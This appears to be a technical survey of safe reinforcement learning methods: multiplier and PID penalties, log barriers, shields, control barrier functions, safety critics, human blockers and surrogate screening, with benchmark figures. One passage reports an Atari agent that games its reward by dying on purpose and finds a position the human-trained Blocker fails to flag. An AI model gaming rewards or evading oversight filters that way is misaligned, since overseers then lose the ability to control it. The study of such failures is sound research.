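When the cost reaches the limit of 25, the multiplier is still 0, so it doesn't constrain the next update. At update 4 the cost is falling but still above the limit, so the multiplier keeps rising until it is twice as large as it should be. The agent then becomes needlessly cautious, the multiplier drops to 0, and the cost exceeds the limit again at update 10. The average cost from update 2 to update 9 is 24.9, which is within the limit, although half of these policies exceed it. Starting with a multiplier of 2 would only delay the first violation from update 2 to update 5.

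Real training runs follow a similar course. The power-plant controller at first followed demand closely but broke its temperature limits, and it stayed within them only after the multipliers had grown. In *HASARD*, Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025) mapped where an agent went in a task based on the video game Doom, where it had to collect health items and avoid poison. The agent first wandered at random, then collected high rewards at high cost, then hardly moved, and finally found a policy that earned reward safely.

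Even a perfectly timed penalty would not prevent every early violation, because the cost critic also has to learn where the dangers are. In *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) consider it nearly impossible for a model-free agent to avoid all violations.

### Ways to damp the swings

The standard multiplier update adds up past violations, which control engineers call integral control. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, added two terms, one for the size of the current violation and one for how fast the cost is changing. With g = J<sub>c</sub>(π) − d, the multiplier becomes

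λ = max(0, K<sub>P</sub> g + K<sub>I</sub> (sum of all g so far) + K<sub>D</sub> (latest change in g)).

If all three gains K are 0.05 in the example above, the multiplier is already 0.5 when the cost reaches 25, because the cost has just risen by 10. The cost then peaks at 32.5 instead of 40 and settles near 25. It still exceeds the budget for five updates in a row.

The right controller gains differ from task to task, according to Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*. Their controller estimates the disturbances that push the cost away from its target and corrects for them, and they report violation rates up to 74% lower. It also lowers the cost limit gradually. If the first policy has a cost of 100, the limit falls smoothly from 100 to 25. The method deliberately allows early violations to avoid abrupt changes in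 the penalty weight.

Sootla and colleagues do the opposite, starting with a stricter budget than the real one and then loosening it. In the example, the cost overshot its limit by 15. With a provisional limit of 10, the same overshoot would have brought the cost to exactly the real budget of 25. This approach seems better suited to a physical robot, provided the agent can learn anything under the stricter limit.

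Other methods change the policy update itself or replace the multiplier:

- P3O multiplies a penalty coefficient by a fixed factor whenever the cost is too high, and shrinks it again when the cost is low enough.
- FOCOPS works out the best new policy near the old one as if it could set every action probability freely, then trains the network to imitate that policy. It still uses a multiplier.
- CRPO improves the return while the measured cost is within the budget, and otherwise reduces the cost.
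- Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) predicts the cost of a new policy before adopting it. Among the policies close to the old one, it picks the one with the highest predicted return whose predicted cost is within the budget. If there is none, it makes a recovery step that only reduces cost.

Of the four, only CPO aims to keep each new policy within the budget before running it. In theory, it nearly satisfies the constraint at every update, but *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) points out that the practical algorithm relies on approximations that sometimes produce unsuitable updates. In the paper's tests, both CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, which combines PPO with a learned multiplier, oscillated around the budget. PPO-Lagrangian swung further, and more of its policies were either strongly unsafe or excessively cautious. The PID version reached the strongly unsafe range less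 often.

### How safe are the final policies?

In *CRAX* (June 2026), Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues compared seven safe methods with plain PPO on eight simulated tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. In one task a robot pushes a block past hazards, and in another a humanoid must walk without exceeding a speed limit. They trained each method for 500 million steps with ten random seeds, then ran the final policies for 128 episodes. They counted a result as safe if the average cost was below 25.

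| Method | Safe results | Highest safe return, out of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12% | 2 |
| PPO with a fixed penalty | 50% | 1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 96% | 2 |
| PPO with PID multiplier | 79% | 1 |
| PPO-Sauté (adds the remaining budget to the state) | 25% | 1 |
| P3O | 71% | 8 |
| FOCOPS | 83% | 6 |
| CRPO | 58% | 3 |

Adding a learned multiplier to PPO clearly helps. Plain PPO was safe in only three of the 24 cases, and its cost reached 1,245 on the humanoid speed task. PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the cost limit once, with a cost of 25.3. P3O exceeded it seven times, but its costs in those cases were all between 25.2 and 29.0, so the gap between the two methods is smaller than the percentages make it look.

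Some policies counted as safe because they did almost nothing. On the hardest version of a task where a six-legged robot must walk with most of its feet off the ground, PPO-Lagrangian had a cost of 1.4 and a return of 0.0. On the middle level of a navigation task, it used only 7.3 of its cost budget and had a return of 16.7, while FOCOPS used 24.6 and had a return of 73.3.

Part of this caution comes from the settings. Reducing PPO's clipping parameter from 0.3 to 0.1 raised PPO-Lagrangian's return on the easiest block-pushing task from 25 to 81, with almost no change in cost. More tuning could therefore change the ranking by return. Rankings also differ between benchmarks. In *HASARD*, the PID version met its limits most consistently, while PPO-Lagrangian's cost fluctuated too much to stay within them consistently because its multiplier was constantly being adjusted.

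### What happened during training

The CRAX table covers only final policies. In an appendix, Tomilin and colleagues report how far four methods exceeded the budget while learning the easiest level of each task. They averaged only the excess across the whole of training, so cautious periods could not cancel dangerous ones, and divided the result by 25.

P3O had the most wins in the main table, but it exceeded the budget most on nearly every task where violations occurred. On the humanoid speed task, its average excess was more than 25 per episode, although its final policy had a cost of only 19.3 and counted as safe. Episodes on this task last at most 2,000 steps, so a run of 500 million steps has at least 250,000 episodes and a total excess of roughly six million units of cost or more.

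One likely reason is that P3O's penalty coefficient started at 0.01 and grew by 10% at a time, so it needed 49 increases to reach 1. P3O also learned fastest. Averaged over training and the tasks, its return was 59% of the best final return of any safe method, compared with 51% for PPO-Lagrangian and 48% for the PID version.

Although the PID version did worse in the main table, it violated the budget less than PPO-Lagrangian on every task where either method went over. On the humanoid speed task, only FOCOPS stayed within the budget throughout, but it hardly learned to walk, with a final return of 228 compared with 2,443 for PPO-Lagrangian. All four methods noticeably exceeded the budget when the robot had to push a block or move in a circle inside a boundary.

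### When the budget is zero

A budget of 25 makes little sense if a single collision is a catastrophe. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) point out in *SB-TRPO* that when the budget d is 0, the multiplier can only rise, because costs are never negative and so neither is J<sub>c</sub>(π) − d. A low starting value permits unsafe behaviour, while a high one can make the agent permanently overcautious.

Wagner and colleagues set the safety limit of ten existing methods to zero and trained them for 20 million steps on simulated tasks. In one task, a robot navigates to goals among many hazards. At the end of training, PPO-Lagrangian completed only 47% of its episodes on this task without an unsafe event, FOCOPS 34% and P3O 64%. CPO reached 86%, but its average return was −1.5, compared with 2.8 for PPO-Lagrangian.

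CPO's recovery step helps to explain the low return. Suppose a room contains a reward and a dangerous button. The agent could enter without pressing the button, but staying out also reduces the cost. Wagner and colleagues prove for a small problem of this form that CPO never becomes more likely to enter. Their method, SB-TRPO, requires each update to achieve only a fixed share (75% in the experiments) of the largest possible cost reduction, and uses the remaining freedom to improve the return. On the navigation task it completed 68% of episodes safely with a return of 2.4, which is a better compromise, but almost a third of the episodes still contained an unsafe event.

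### Log barriers

A log barrier raises the price before the agent reaches the limit. For a cost budget, the agent maximises

J<sub>r</sub>(π) + η log(d − J<sub>c</sub>(π)),

where η is a small positive number and d − J<sub>c</sub>(π) is the safety margin. As the margin shrinks towards zero, the logarithm falls towards minus infinity. The price of one more unit of cost is η divided by the margin. With η = 1 and a budget of 25, the price is 0.05 at a cost of 5, 1 at a cost of 24 and 10 at a cost of 24.9. If each unit of cost earns one unit of return, the best policy has a cost of 24. The agent gives up the last unit of return in exchange for a margin, and a smaller η would bring it closer to the limit.

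The barrier works only if the agent starts on the safe side and never jumps across. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, November 2026) shows how to ensure this when the only data are people's judgments of a language model's answers. Evaluators compare pairs of answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, and judge whether single answers are acceptable. The goal is to maximise helpfulness while keeping average harmlessness above a threshold.

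"Zeroth-order" means that the method does not calculate the slope of the objective directly. It changes the model's weights slightly in random directions, and evaluators compare the resulting answers with the original ones. People also see the altered policies' answers, so these policies have to be safe too.

At each update, the method estimates the safety margin and uses the low end of its confidence interval, which strengthens the barrier. It also estimates how fast the margin could shrink in the direction of the update, and limits the step so that the margin shrinks by at most half. Chen and colleagues prove that, with a probability chosen in advance, every policy the method runs satisfies the constraints, including the randomly altered ones.

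The proof needs several assumptions. The first policy must be known to meet every threshold by a margin. Small changes to the weights must have effects bounded by known constants. Near a threshold, some change to the weights must improve all the nearly violated constraints at once, or the agent could get stuck between them. The evaluators' choices must also depend on the quality of the answers through a known formula, which is doubtful for real people. Even if these assumptions hold, the constraint covers only the average over answers, so individual answers can still be harmful.

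Chen and colleagues compared their barrier method with one that uses multipliers. On a small artificial problem with three constraints, 67% to 69% of the multiplier method's successive policies broke a constraint. In a second experiment, they trained eight parameters added to a three-billion-parameter language model, using other models to simulate the evaluators, and 43.5% of the multiplier method's policies were unsafe. The barrier method had no violations in either experiment, but it improved more slowly. It raised the language model's helpfulness score from 2.39 to 2.74, while the multiplier method reached 2.94.

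The guarantee also requires a lot of data. Halving the permitted loss of return multiplies the leading term in the number of trajectories by 64 and in the number of human judgments by 256. Each update in the language-model experiment used 1,024 answers, each judged by 256 simulated evaluators, plus the pairwise comparisons. Over 300 updates, the total is well over 100 million judgments, far more than a company could reasonably collect from people.

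### Which policies do the promises cover?

Theory for multiplier methods mostly concerns the final policy. Wagner and colleagues cite an early method that converges to a safe policy under additional assumptions, including that every local optimum is safe. This result does not cover the policies before convergence, and CRAX shows that a safe final policy can follow a long period of violations. The proof for SB-TRPO also shows that cost never rises from one update to the next in an idealised version of the method. But the first policy may be very dangerous, and Wagner and colleagues assume that training takes place in a simulator or another controlled setting.

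CPO guarantees that every update stays within the limit, but only approximately and only if its cost predictions are accurate. Among the methods here, only the log barrier has a proof that every policy it runs stays within the limit with high probability. Some methods that learn a model of the system offer similar guarantees, also under strong assumptions. PPO-Lagrangian's 96% in CRAX is therefore the wrong figure to rely on when training a physical robot, because it describes the final policy and the robot also has to survive the earlier ones.

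## How can a dangerous action be stopped before it is taken?

A filter placed between the policy and the machine can check each action the policy proposes before it reaches the motors. If the filter is reliable, even a terrible policy is harmless, so the filter can protect the agent from the first episode onward. A safety budget, by contrast, applies to a whole policy, and an agent often discovers that a policy exceeds the budget only by running it.

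The filter has to check whether an action leaves some way of staying safe afterwards, not only whether the next state is forbidden. A car heading for a cliff may still be on solid ground after its next action but be going too fast to stop. The information for this check can come from a formal model, an equation of motion, recorded accidents or a person.

### Shields

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute a filter called a shield before learning starts. In their example, an agent controls the inlet valve of a 100-litre hot-water tank and learns to save heating energy. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve has to stay in each position for at least three seconds to limit wear. The designers know that 0 to 1 litres per second flow out and that 1 to 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open, but they do not know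 how energy use depends on the water level.

The computation treats the task as a game in which the agent sets the valve and an opponent picks any flow within the known limits. It first marks as lost every state that breaks a rule. It then marks as lost every state in which all actions could lead to a lost state, and repeats this step until it finds no more such states. In each remaining state, at least one action keeps the agent out of the lost states whatever the opponent does. The shield allows only such actions.

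In the tank, the shield does not let the agent open the valve when the level is above 93 litres. An open valve must stay open for three seconds, during which up to six litres could flow in and none out. From 93 litres the level reaches 99 at most, but from 94 it could reach 100. A check that looked only one second ahead would still let the agent open the valve at 97 litres.

The model can be coarse, because it needs to include only what matters for safety. The game for the tank has 602 states and leaves out heating costs. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that, under this model, the shield never forbids more than it must. But the safety proof covers only systems that behave as the model allows. If a faulty valve lets in 3 litres per second, opening it at 93 litres can raise the level to 102.

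### Moving an action to the nearest safe one

A steering angle or motor force can take infinitely many values, so a filter cannot go through a list of them. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, add a safety layer that changes the proposed action as little as possible. It monitors a safety signal c(s), such as a temperature, which must stay below a limit C. From past data, a neural network learns how strongly the action affects the signal within one step, written g(s). The layer then picks the action a closest to the proposed one that satisfies

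c(s) + g(s) · a ≤ C.

Suppose a delivery robot sets its speed ten times a second and must stay at least 0.3 metres from a wall. The safety signal is the negative of the distance, so it must not exceed −0.3. The robot is 0.5 metres away, and if it moves towards the wall at a metres per second, it gets 0.1a metres closer in one step. The inequality −0.5 + 0.1a ≤ −0.3 therefore allows speeds up to 2 metres per second. If the policy proposes 3, the safety layer sends 2 instead.

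Looking one step ahead is not enough for a fast car. Suppose a car is approaching a stationary lorry at 10 metres per second and can brake at up to 5 m/s². It needs 10 metres to stop. If each step lasts a tenth of a second, full braking changes the car's position by only 2.5 centimetres in one step. A one-step check on distance would therefore intervene when the lorry was about a metre away, which is too late. Dalal and colleagues allow for inertia by setting the limit some way before the real boundary, but for this car the margin would have to be at least 10 metres.

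A control barrier function includes the car's momentum in the measure of safety. Let D be the distance to the lorry, v the speed and b the strongest possible braking. The stopping distance is v²/(2b), so the safety margin is

h = D − v²/(2b).

The filter requires dh/dt ≥ −k h, where k is a positive number that the designer chooses. The margin may shrink quickly while it is large, but it may not shrink at all once it reaches zero. For the car, this becomes a limit on the acceleration a:

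a ≤ b (k h / v − 1).

At a distance of 12 metres, h is 2. With k = 1, the acceleration limit is 5 × (0.2 − 1) = −4 m/s², so the car must brake at 4 m/s² or more. If the policy outputs an acceleration of 1 m/s², the filter replaces it with −4 m/s², the nearest allowed value. At 40 metres the limit is +10 m/s², so the filter does not change the same output.

Engineers have used this technique for adaptive cruise control. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) covers a car with limited force following another car whose speed varies. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) adds a road whose slope is uncertain.

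The designer has to know how the system moves and how strongly it can respond. If a wet road reduces the maximum braking from 5 to 4 m/s², the stopping distance at 10 metres per second is 12.5 metres. A car 12 metres from the lorry then can't stop in time, but the filter still calculates a margin of 2 metres. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, add that a barrier function may require more force than the motors can deliver. They instead use a predictive filter, which simulates several steps with a model whose error has a known bound. This filter accepts an action only if a safe route to a known safe region remains. It needs more computing at every step.

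Dalal and colleagues tested their layer on four simulated tasks, with ten runs each, and recorded no violations while the agent learned. The agent also learned faster with the layer than without it. In two tasks with a spaceship between walls, the agent learned nothing useful without the layer because collisions kept ending its episodes early.

The count of zero excludes any violations during the collection of the layer's training data, which came from 1,000 episodes of random actions per task. These episodes ended when time ran out or the agent violated a constraint. Dalal and colleagues argue that on a real system the constraint would be stricter than the true limit, and a cautious controller would take over when the agent violated it. They also found that when the agent repeated one random action throughout each episode, the network's predictions were more accurate but the layer worked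 less well, probably because the data were less varied.

### Learning to recognise danger

Nobody can easily write down a barrier function for a robot that sees its surroundings through a camera. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, train a neural network called a safety critic to estimate the risk of each action. Let c be 1 in a forbidden state, where the episode ends, and 0 elsewhere. The critic learns

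Q<sub>risk</sub>(s, a) = c + (1 − c) γ<sub>risk</sub> E[ Q<sub>risk</sub>(s′, a′) ],

which is the probability of a future violation, with later violations counting for less. One policy pursues the task and another, the recovery policy, tries to reduce the risk. If the task policy proposes an action whose estimated risk is above a threshold, the recovery policy acts instead. Wendl and colleagues also switch to a fallback policy, but they use a learned model of the system to decide when.

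The discount determines how early the recovery policy takes over. With γ<sub>risk</sub> = 0.8 and a threshold of 0.2, a certain crash seven steps away has a risk of 0.21, so the recovery policy takes over. At eight steps the risk is 0.17, and the task policy stays in control. If recovery takes more than seven steps, it starts too late to prevent the crash.

A critic can't learn about danger from safe data alone. If the data contain no violations, c is always 0, and a critic that outputs 0 for every action, and so approves them all, satisfies the equation.

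Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore deliberately caused violations before training. In the navigation tasks, they placed the agent at various points and steered it into the nearest obstacle. In another task, a gripper had to lift one block without toppling its neighbours, so they guided the gripper towards the block and added random movements near the block. They collected 20,000 steps for this task, but 1,000 were enough for good results.

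Engineers can also use accident records from other tasks as examples of dangerous actions, or let the agent cross a stricter limit than the real one, as Dalal and colleagues suggest. A simulator can supply crashes without real damage, but these are useful only if they resemble real ones. A person can also label an action as dangerous and block it, which provides an example without the damage.

Recovery RL reduced accidents but did not eliminate them. In six simulated tasks, its ratio of successes to violations was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method. On a surgical robot that had to avoid obstacles, the ratio was about three times as high, though each method was run only three times. In most tasks, the recovery policy was already active when violations occurred, so the critic had usually detected the danger but the recovery failed.

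The method has no formal guarantee and depends heavily on the examples. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, object that data are often too limited to cover the dangers in the settings where safety matters most. A critic may then miss an unfamiliar kind of accident until it has happened.

### A human who blocks actions

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person watch an agent learn three Atari games and block every catastrophic action. Since nothing in these games does real harm, the researchers chose which events to count as catastrophes. In Pong, for example, they counted moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen, and in Road Runner, losing a life on the first level. After 4.5 hours, a neural network trained on the person's decisions, called the Blocker, took over the blocking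 for another 12 to 24 hours.

The Blocker prevented every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders. In Road Runner it reduced the death rate from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. An earlier version for this game had failed after 16 million frames. Dying at the right moment let the agent repeat the first level, where it scored more than on the second. The Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but the agent learned to wait in the top right corner of the screen for its pursuer, the Coyote, to kill it, and the Blocker did not recognise this unusual position as dangerous. Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the training data, which reduced the death rate by a factor of 20.

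The main obstacle is labour. Saunders and colleagues estimate the time a person must spend as

time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed.

For Pong, this was 0.8 seconds per observation × 166 observations per attempt to enter the forbidden area × 120 examples, or about four and a half hours. The untrained agent made such attempts often, but once it had learned to avoid the area, it tried only once in about 100,000 observations. Collecting 120 examples at that rate would take 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges, the estimate is at least a year, because an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every ledge.

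The agent could ask a person for help only in unfamiliar situations, as in Plaut and colleagues' theory, but then it must never fail to ask when it meets a new danger. The person must also recognise the danger in time and know a safe alternative. Saunders and colleagues tested only catastrophes that a last-moment correction could prevent. In Pong, the mistake that loses a point often happens hundreds of frames before the loss, so a person who steps in at the last moment can't prevent it.

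While a physical robot learns, human operators generally still have to monitor it, decide when to intervene and supply the correction, according to *UniIntervene++* (October 2026). The paper proposes a second learning agent that decides when to take over, what to do and when to return control, with a human as a backstop.

### Learning without leaving the safe set

An agent does not need examples of danger if it never leaves a region known to be safe. In *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (April 2026), Lim, Jeong and Lee collect all data with a behaviour policy that stays inside such a region. This policy must be random enough to try different actions, but it does not have to be good at the task.

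Ordinary DQN would learn badly from such data. If it overrates an action that the behaviour policy avoids, no trial ever corrects the error. Lim and colleagues therefore replace the maximum in DQN's target with an average weighted by the behaviour policy:

y = r + γ τ log Σ<sub>a′</sub> π<sub>b</sub>(a′|s′) exp( Q(s′, a′) / τ ).

Here π<sub>b</sub> is the behaviour policy, adjusted slightly so that every action has a nonzero probability, and τ determines how closely the agent follows that policy. Suppose the behaviour policy picks one action 99% of the time and another 1%, and their estimated values are 10 and 12 respectively. DQN would use 12 as the value of the next state. With τ = 1, the new formula gives 10.06, so the doubtful estimate of 12 has little influence.

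In FrozenLake, a small grid with holes in the ice, the method learned a better policy than the one that had collected the data (the behaviour policy). On the cart-pole task with two actions, it reached the best possible return, while most competing methods failed or were unstable. It also tilted the pole less than other methods with the same return. But with continuous actions and a poorly estimated behaviour policy, it became too cautious and performed badly.

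Training is only as safe as the behaviour policy. Lim and colleagues assume that this policy stays in the safe set, but concede that in practice it may leave that set with a small probability. When they learn the behaviour policy from past records, they do not run it during training. The finished policy isn't strictly safe either. By their formula, it would pick the doubtful action in the example about 7% of the time, compared with 1% for the behaviour policy.

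### How the safe region and the model enlarge each other

An agent that stays in a fixed safe region may never find the best policy. Yang and colleagues show how the region can grow. Their method starts with an uncertain model that gives a set of possible next states for each state and action. A feasible zone is a set of state-action pairs. From each pair, every possible next state is allowed and has at least one action that keeps the agent in the zone. An agent that stays in the zone can therefore remain safe forever.

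The method alternates between two steps. It first computes the largest feasible zone under the current model. The agent then explores this zone, and the results rule out some of the next states that the model had allowed outside it. With a more precise model, the zone can grow, and exploring the larger zone provides more data. The process stops when neither the zone nor the model can improve.

The method assumes smooth dynamics, with a known limit on how fast outcomes can change, so that it can draw conclusions about untried actions. For example, under the old model, an untried action might take a robot anywhere from position 7 to 13, with a drop at 12. If data on similar actions narrow this range to 9 to 11, the method may be able to approve the action. Yang and colleagues prove that without some such assumption, the zone can't grow beyond what the first model allows.

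In three small simulated tasks, the agent never violated a constraint. The final zone covered 100% of the largest possible zone for an object pushed along a line, 52% for a pendulum and 96% for a unicycle avoiding an obstacle. The results depend heavily on the estimate of L. In the first task, where the true value was 1.73, the agent still found the full zone with an estimate of 1.90, but only about 1% of it with 2.00. An estimate that is too low is worse, because the method may then allow a dangerous action.

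The method also assumes that the first model contains the truth, that chance plays no role and that the agent can start from any state. It currently goes through every combination of state and action, so computing time grows with the cube of the number of combinations. Yang and colleagues suggest using neural networks for larger problems, but the method's exact guarantees would not automatically carry over.

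### Does the agent come to depend on the filter?

If a filter always brakes in time, an agent that never brakes earns the same reward as one that brakes by itself, so the reward doesn't teach it to brake. It may then crash as soon as someone removes the filter. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues argue that this dependence on the filter doesn't matter if the filter stays on, and they consider it a mistake to add the filter only after training. In their experiment with a small drone, a PPO controller trained without the filter followed its path poorly once the filter was active, while one trained with the filter flew more smoothly and accurately.

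Sometimes the filter can't stay, for example because it needs a human or more computing power than the robot has. One remedy is to penalise interventions by replacing the reward r with

r − α ‖a<sub>proposed</sub> − a<sub>executed</sub>‖²,

where α sets the size of the penalty. When the filter changes the car's acceleration from +1 to −4, the correction is 5, and with α = 0.1 the agent loses 2.5 points. It could have proposed −4 itself and had the same result without the loss. In theory, the best policy therefore never needs correcting, but Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues stress that nothing guarantees that the agent finds it.

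*Safety-Aware Multi-Agent Learning for Dynamic Network Bridging* (2024) measured how often agents that had to maintain communication coverage triggered a filter. Agents trained without the filter triggered it 27.0 times per episode when it was applied afterward. Training with the filter reduced this to 20.5, and adding penalties reduced it to 15.3, which is still frequent. The penalties also lowered coverage from 50% to 45%.

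Saunders and colleagues penalized their Pong agent for every blocked action, but it still attempted a catastrophe in about 1% of episodes after it had mastered the game. The attempts stopped only when the researchers switched off both learning and random choice of actions. Further learning had apparently undone the network's earlier training to avoid catastrophes. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that a shield that replaces unsafe actions must remain active after training, whether or not the agent is penalized.

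In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021) have a backup policy intervene when the learning agent chooses an action that is too much riskier than what the backup policy would do. The backup policy then brings the real system to safety, but for the agent the episode ends at the intervention with a reward of −1. The agent can't gain reward from the rescue, so it has an incentive to avoid interventions.

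Wagener and colleagues prove that the finished policy is nearly as safe without the filter as the backup policy, provided that the agent solves this modified task almost perfectly and the risk estimates meet certain conditions. The price is a possible loss of return of up to

2P / (1 − γ),

plus a small learning error, where P is the probability that the filter would interrupt the best policy. With γ = 0.99, rewards between 0 and 1 and P = 5%, the loss can reach 10 points out of a possible 100. If the filter would interrupt the best policy half the time, the bound is 100 and guarantees nothing. An overcautious filter can therefore keep the agent from ever learning the best way to do the task, even if that way is safe.

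## How does a surrogate model screen policies before a real trial?

Besides filtering single actions while a machine is running, an engineer can screen whole policies beforehand. The engineer uses a surrogate model to predict how well each policy would do, and gives a real trial only to those that score well. Designers of turbine blades and proteins have searched this way because scoring a design on a model takes far fewer resources than running a detailed simulation or a laboratory test.

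Evolutionary Surrogate-Assisted Prescription (ESP), which Francon and colleagues compared with DQN and PPO, applies this idea to policies. Earlier projects used the same components to design web pages and to find recipes for growing basil, where a bad trial does little harm. Francon and colleagues argue that ESP also makes learning safer, because only policies selected on the surrogate run on the real system.

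### How the loop works

Evolutionary search works on a population of policies, which in ESP are small neural networks. In each generation, the algorithm scores every network and keeps the best tenth unchanged. It replaces the rest with offspring, each made by mixing the weights of two good parents and multiplying about one weight in ten by a random factor close to 1. The method requires only a score for each policy, so it works without gradients.

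Direct evolution scores policies by running them on the real system. This is dangerous because every offspring has to run, including the many that are worse than their parents. With 50 policies and five episodes for each, a single generation takes 250 real episodes.

ESP takes the scores from a learned model instead, the Predictor, which estimates the outcome of an action in a given context. The policies are called Prescriptors. For tasks with many steps, the loop runs as follows:

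1. Let a few agents act at random on the real system. Record each state, each action and the discounted reward that followed.
2. Train the Predictor on all records so far to estimate this reward from the state and the action.
3. Evolve the Prescriptors for some generations, using the Predictor to score them.
4. Run the best few Prescriptors, the elites, on the real system and add their data to the records.
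5. Go back to step 2, until an elite solves the task or progress stops.

If the records contain N states s<sub>1</sub>, …, s<sub>N</sub> and Q̂ is the Predictor's estimate, a policy π gets the score

F(π) = (1/N) [ Q̂(s<sub>1</sub>, π(s<sub>1</sub>)) + … + Q̂(s<sub>N</sub>, π(s<sub>N</sub>)) ].

The Predictor learns from what happened after each recorded action, when the agent that took the action also chose the later ones. The score therefore estimates how well things would go if the candidate chose one action and the old agents chose the rest. It does not estimate how well the candidate would do if it chose every action in an episode.

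In the cart-pole task, Francon and colleagues used rewards that made falls easy to recognise. Each step earned 1 point, except the last, which earned 2,000 for a full episode and −2,000 for a fall. With a discount factor of 0.9, the target for an action is about −690 ten steps before a fall and roughly zero fifty steps before. The Predictor therefore learns mainly how close the pole is to falling. The paper describes these large final rewards only for ESP's Predictor, so they may explain part of ESP's lead over the other methods.

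The number of real trials saved depends on the settings. The table counts one round of the loop in each of the three experiments.

| Task | Policies scored on the surrogate | Real episodes in ESP | Real episodes for as many generations of direct evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function approximation | 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 |
| Cart-pole | 250 | 25 | 1,250 |
| Flappy Bird | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |

Scoring policies on the surrogate takes a little computation. If the 25 random episodes that start the cart-pole experiment last 20 steps each, they provide 500 states, and scoring 250 policies on all of them takes 125,000 predictions.

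### Three experiments

The first task has one context C and one action A, both numbers between −10 and 10. The outcome is

O = −|A − 3 sin(C/2)|,

so the best action follows a wave, and each unit of distance from it costs one point. An episode is a single action. After ten random actions, ESP alternated between 20 generations on the Predictor and one real episode with the top policy. It found the wave within 50 episodes and matched it almost exactly by episode 125. PPO and direct evolution were still far off after 1,000 episodes. Even after 3,000, neither had found a policy as good as the one ESP reached in a few hundred.

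The number of generations helps explain the gap between ESP and direct evolution. ESP had gone through about 2,300 generations by episode 125, while direct evolution had completed ten by episode 1,000. Direct evolution also scored each policy on a single random context, so a bad policy could get a high score by luck.

The Predictor became accurate only near the best actions. ESP saves real trials by not running episodes on actions that already look poor, but this also leaves the Predictor unreliable for most of the actions that a safety check might have to rule out.

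The cart-pole experiment used episodes of at most 200 steps and a population of 50. Every five generations, the five elites ran for five episodes each. ESP stopped when an elite balanced the pole for all 200 steps in all five of its episodes, or after 160 generations. Running all 160 generations took 800 real episodes. Direct evolution can complete only about three generations in 800 episodes.

Francon and colleagues compared ESP with direct evolution, PPO and double DQN, running each method ten times. ESP learned faster, soon varied much less between runs, and had lower average regret throughout training. The researchers tuned how often PPO updated its policy but otherwise left DQN and PPO at their default settings.

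In Flappy Bird, a player steers a bird through gaps between pipes by choosing when to flap. An episode ends at the first collision or after two minutes. The Predictor was a random forest, which averages many decision trees. The ten best policies of each generation played ten real episodes each. ESP found a policy that completed the course after about 80,000 episodes. Direct evolution settled on a worse policy, although it ran about ten times as long. The experiment did not include DQN or PPO.

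This is a good result for the search method but a poor one for safe exploration. 80,000 full episodes of two minutes each would take 111 days. Every shorter episode ended in a collision, so if half the episodes ended early, the bird crashed 40,000 times before ESP solved the game.

### Why an inaccurate surrogate can help

ESP beat direct evolution in Flappy Bird even though its surrogate only approximated the game. Francon and colleagues think the approximation itself helped. Flapping one frame too late can end an episode, so two nearly identical policies may have very different returns. A model fitted to many episodes smooths out these differences, a form of regularisation that makes better policies easier to find.

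The policies also smooth out errors in the model. A Prescriptor uses one set of weights for every state, so it cannot easily fit each of the Predictor's errors. It must also keep scoring well as new Predictors replace old ones, up to 32 times in a full cart-pole run. A policy that relies on one Predictor's mistake loses its advantage when the next Predictor does not repeat it. *Optimizing the Design of an Artificial Pancreas to Improve Diabetes Management* (2024), which applies ESP to diabetes, adds that the Predictors' improvement gives the policies a natural curriculum.

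These explanations are plausible, but the Flappy Bird result is weak evidence for them. In *EVOTER* (2022), Shahrzad, Hodjat and Miikkulainen evolved short lists of if-then rules instead of neural networks. Without a surrogate, they typically found perfect Flappy Bird policies within 400 generations. The earlier experiment may therefore have failed as much because of the form of the policy as because of the jumps in the returns.

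Better evidence comes from research on a different kind of search. *PWM* (Georgiev, Giridhar and colleagues, 2024) studied methods that follow the gradient of a learned model. One example was to find the angle that sends a ball farthest when a wall stops the ball if it hits. The distance changes abruptly at the angle where the ball just clears the wall. Gradient descent on the true function ended 16.85 short of the optimum. It ended only 3.47 short on a smooth model with an average error of 1.13, but 16.05 short on a more accurate model with an error of 0.71.

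Georgiev and colleagues also trained policies for five simulated robots. Policies trained on a smooth learned model reached higher rewards than those from a similar method that used the true simulator, although the learned-model method did not scale well to the robot with the most actuators. The higher rewards support the explanation for ESP only indirectly, because evolution does not follow gradients.

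Smoothing can also hide danger. Suppose a car can take a bend at up to 20 metres per second but leaves the road above that speed, so that the return drops from 100 to 0. A smooth model might predict a return of 60 at 20.5 metres per second. This gradual drop in predicted return helps the search find the right region, but some policies that exceed the speed limit for the bend may score well enough to get a real trial.

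### Does screening make the real trials safe?

evolution.ml's *Sequential Decision Making*, a summary page for the ESP experiments, calls the method "more sample-efficient, reliable, and safe". The evidence for the last word is lower regret. In cart-pole, a fall costs reward, so lower regret does mean fewer or later falls. But the experiments contain no separate cost and no safety budget, so ESP would prefer a policy that broke a safety rule if it earned more reward.

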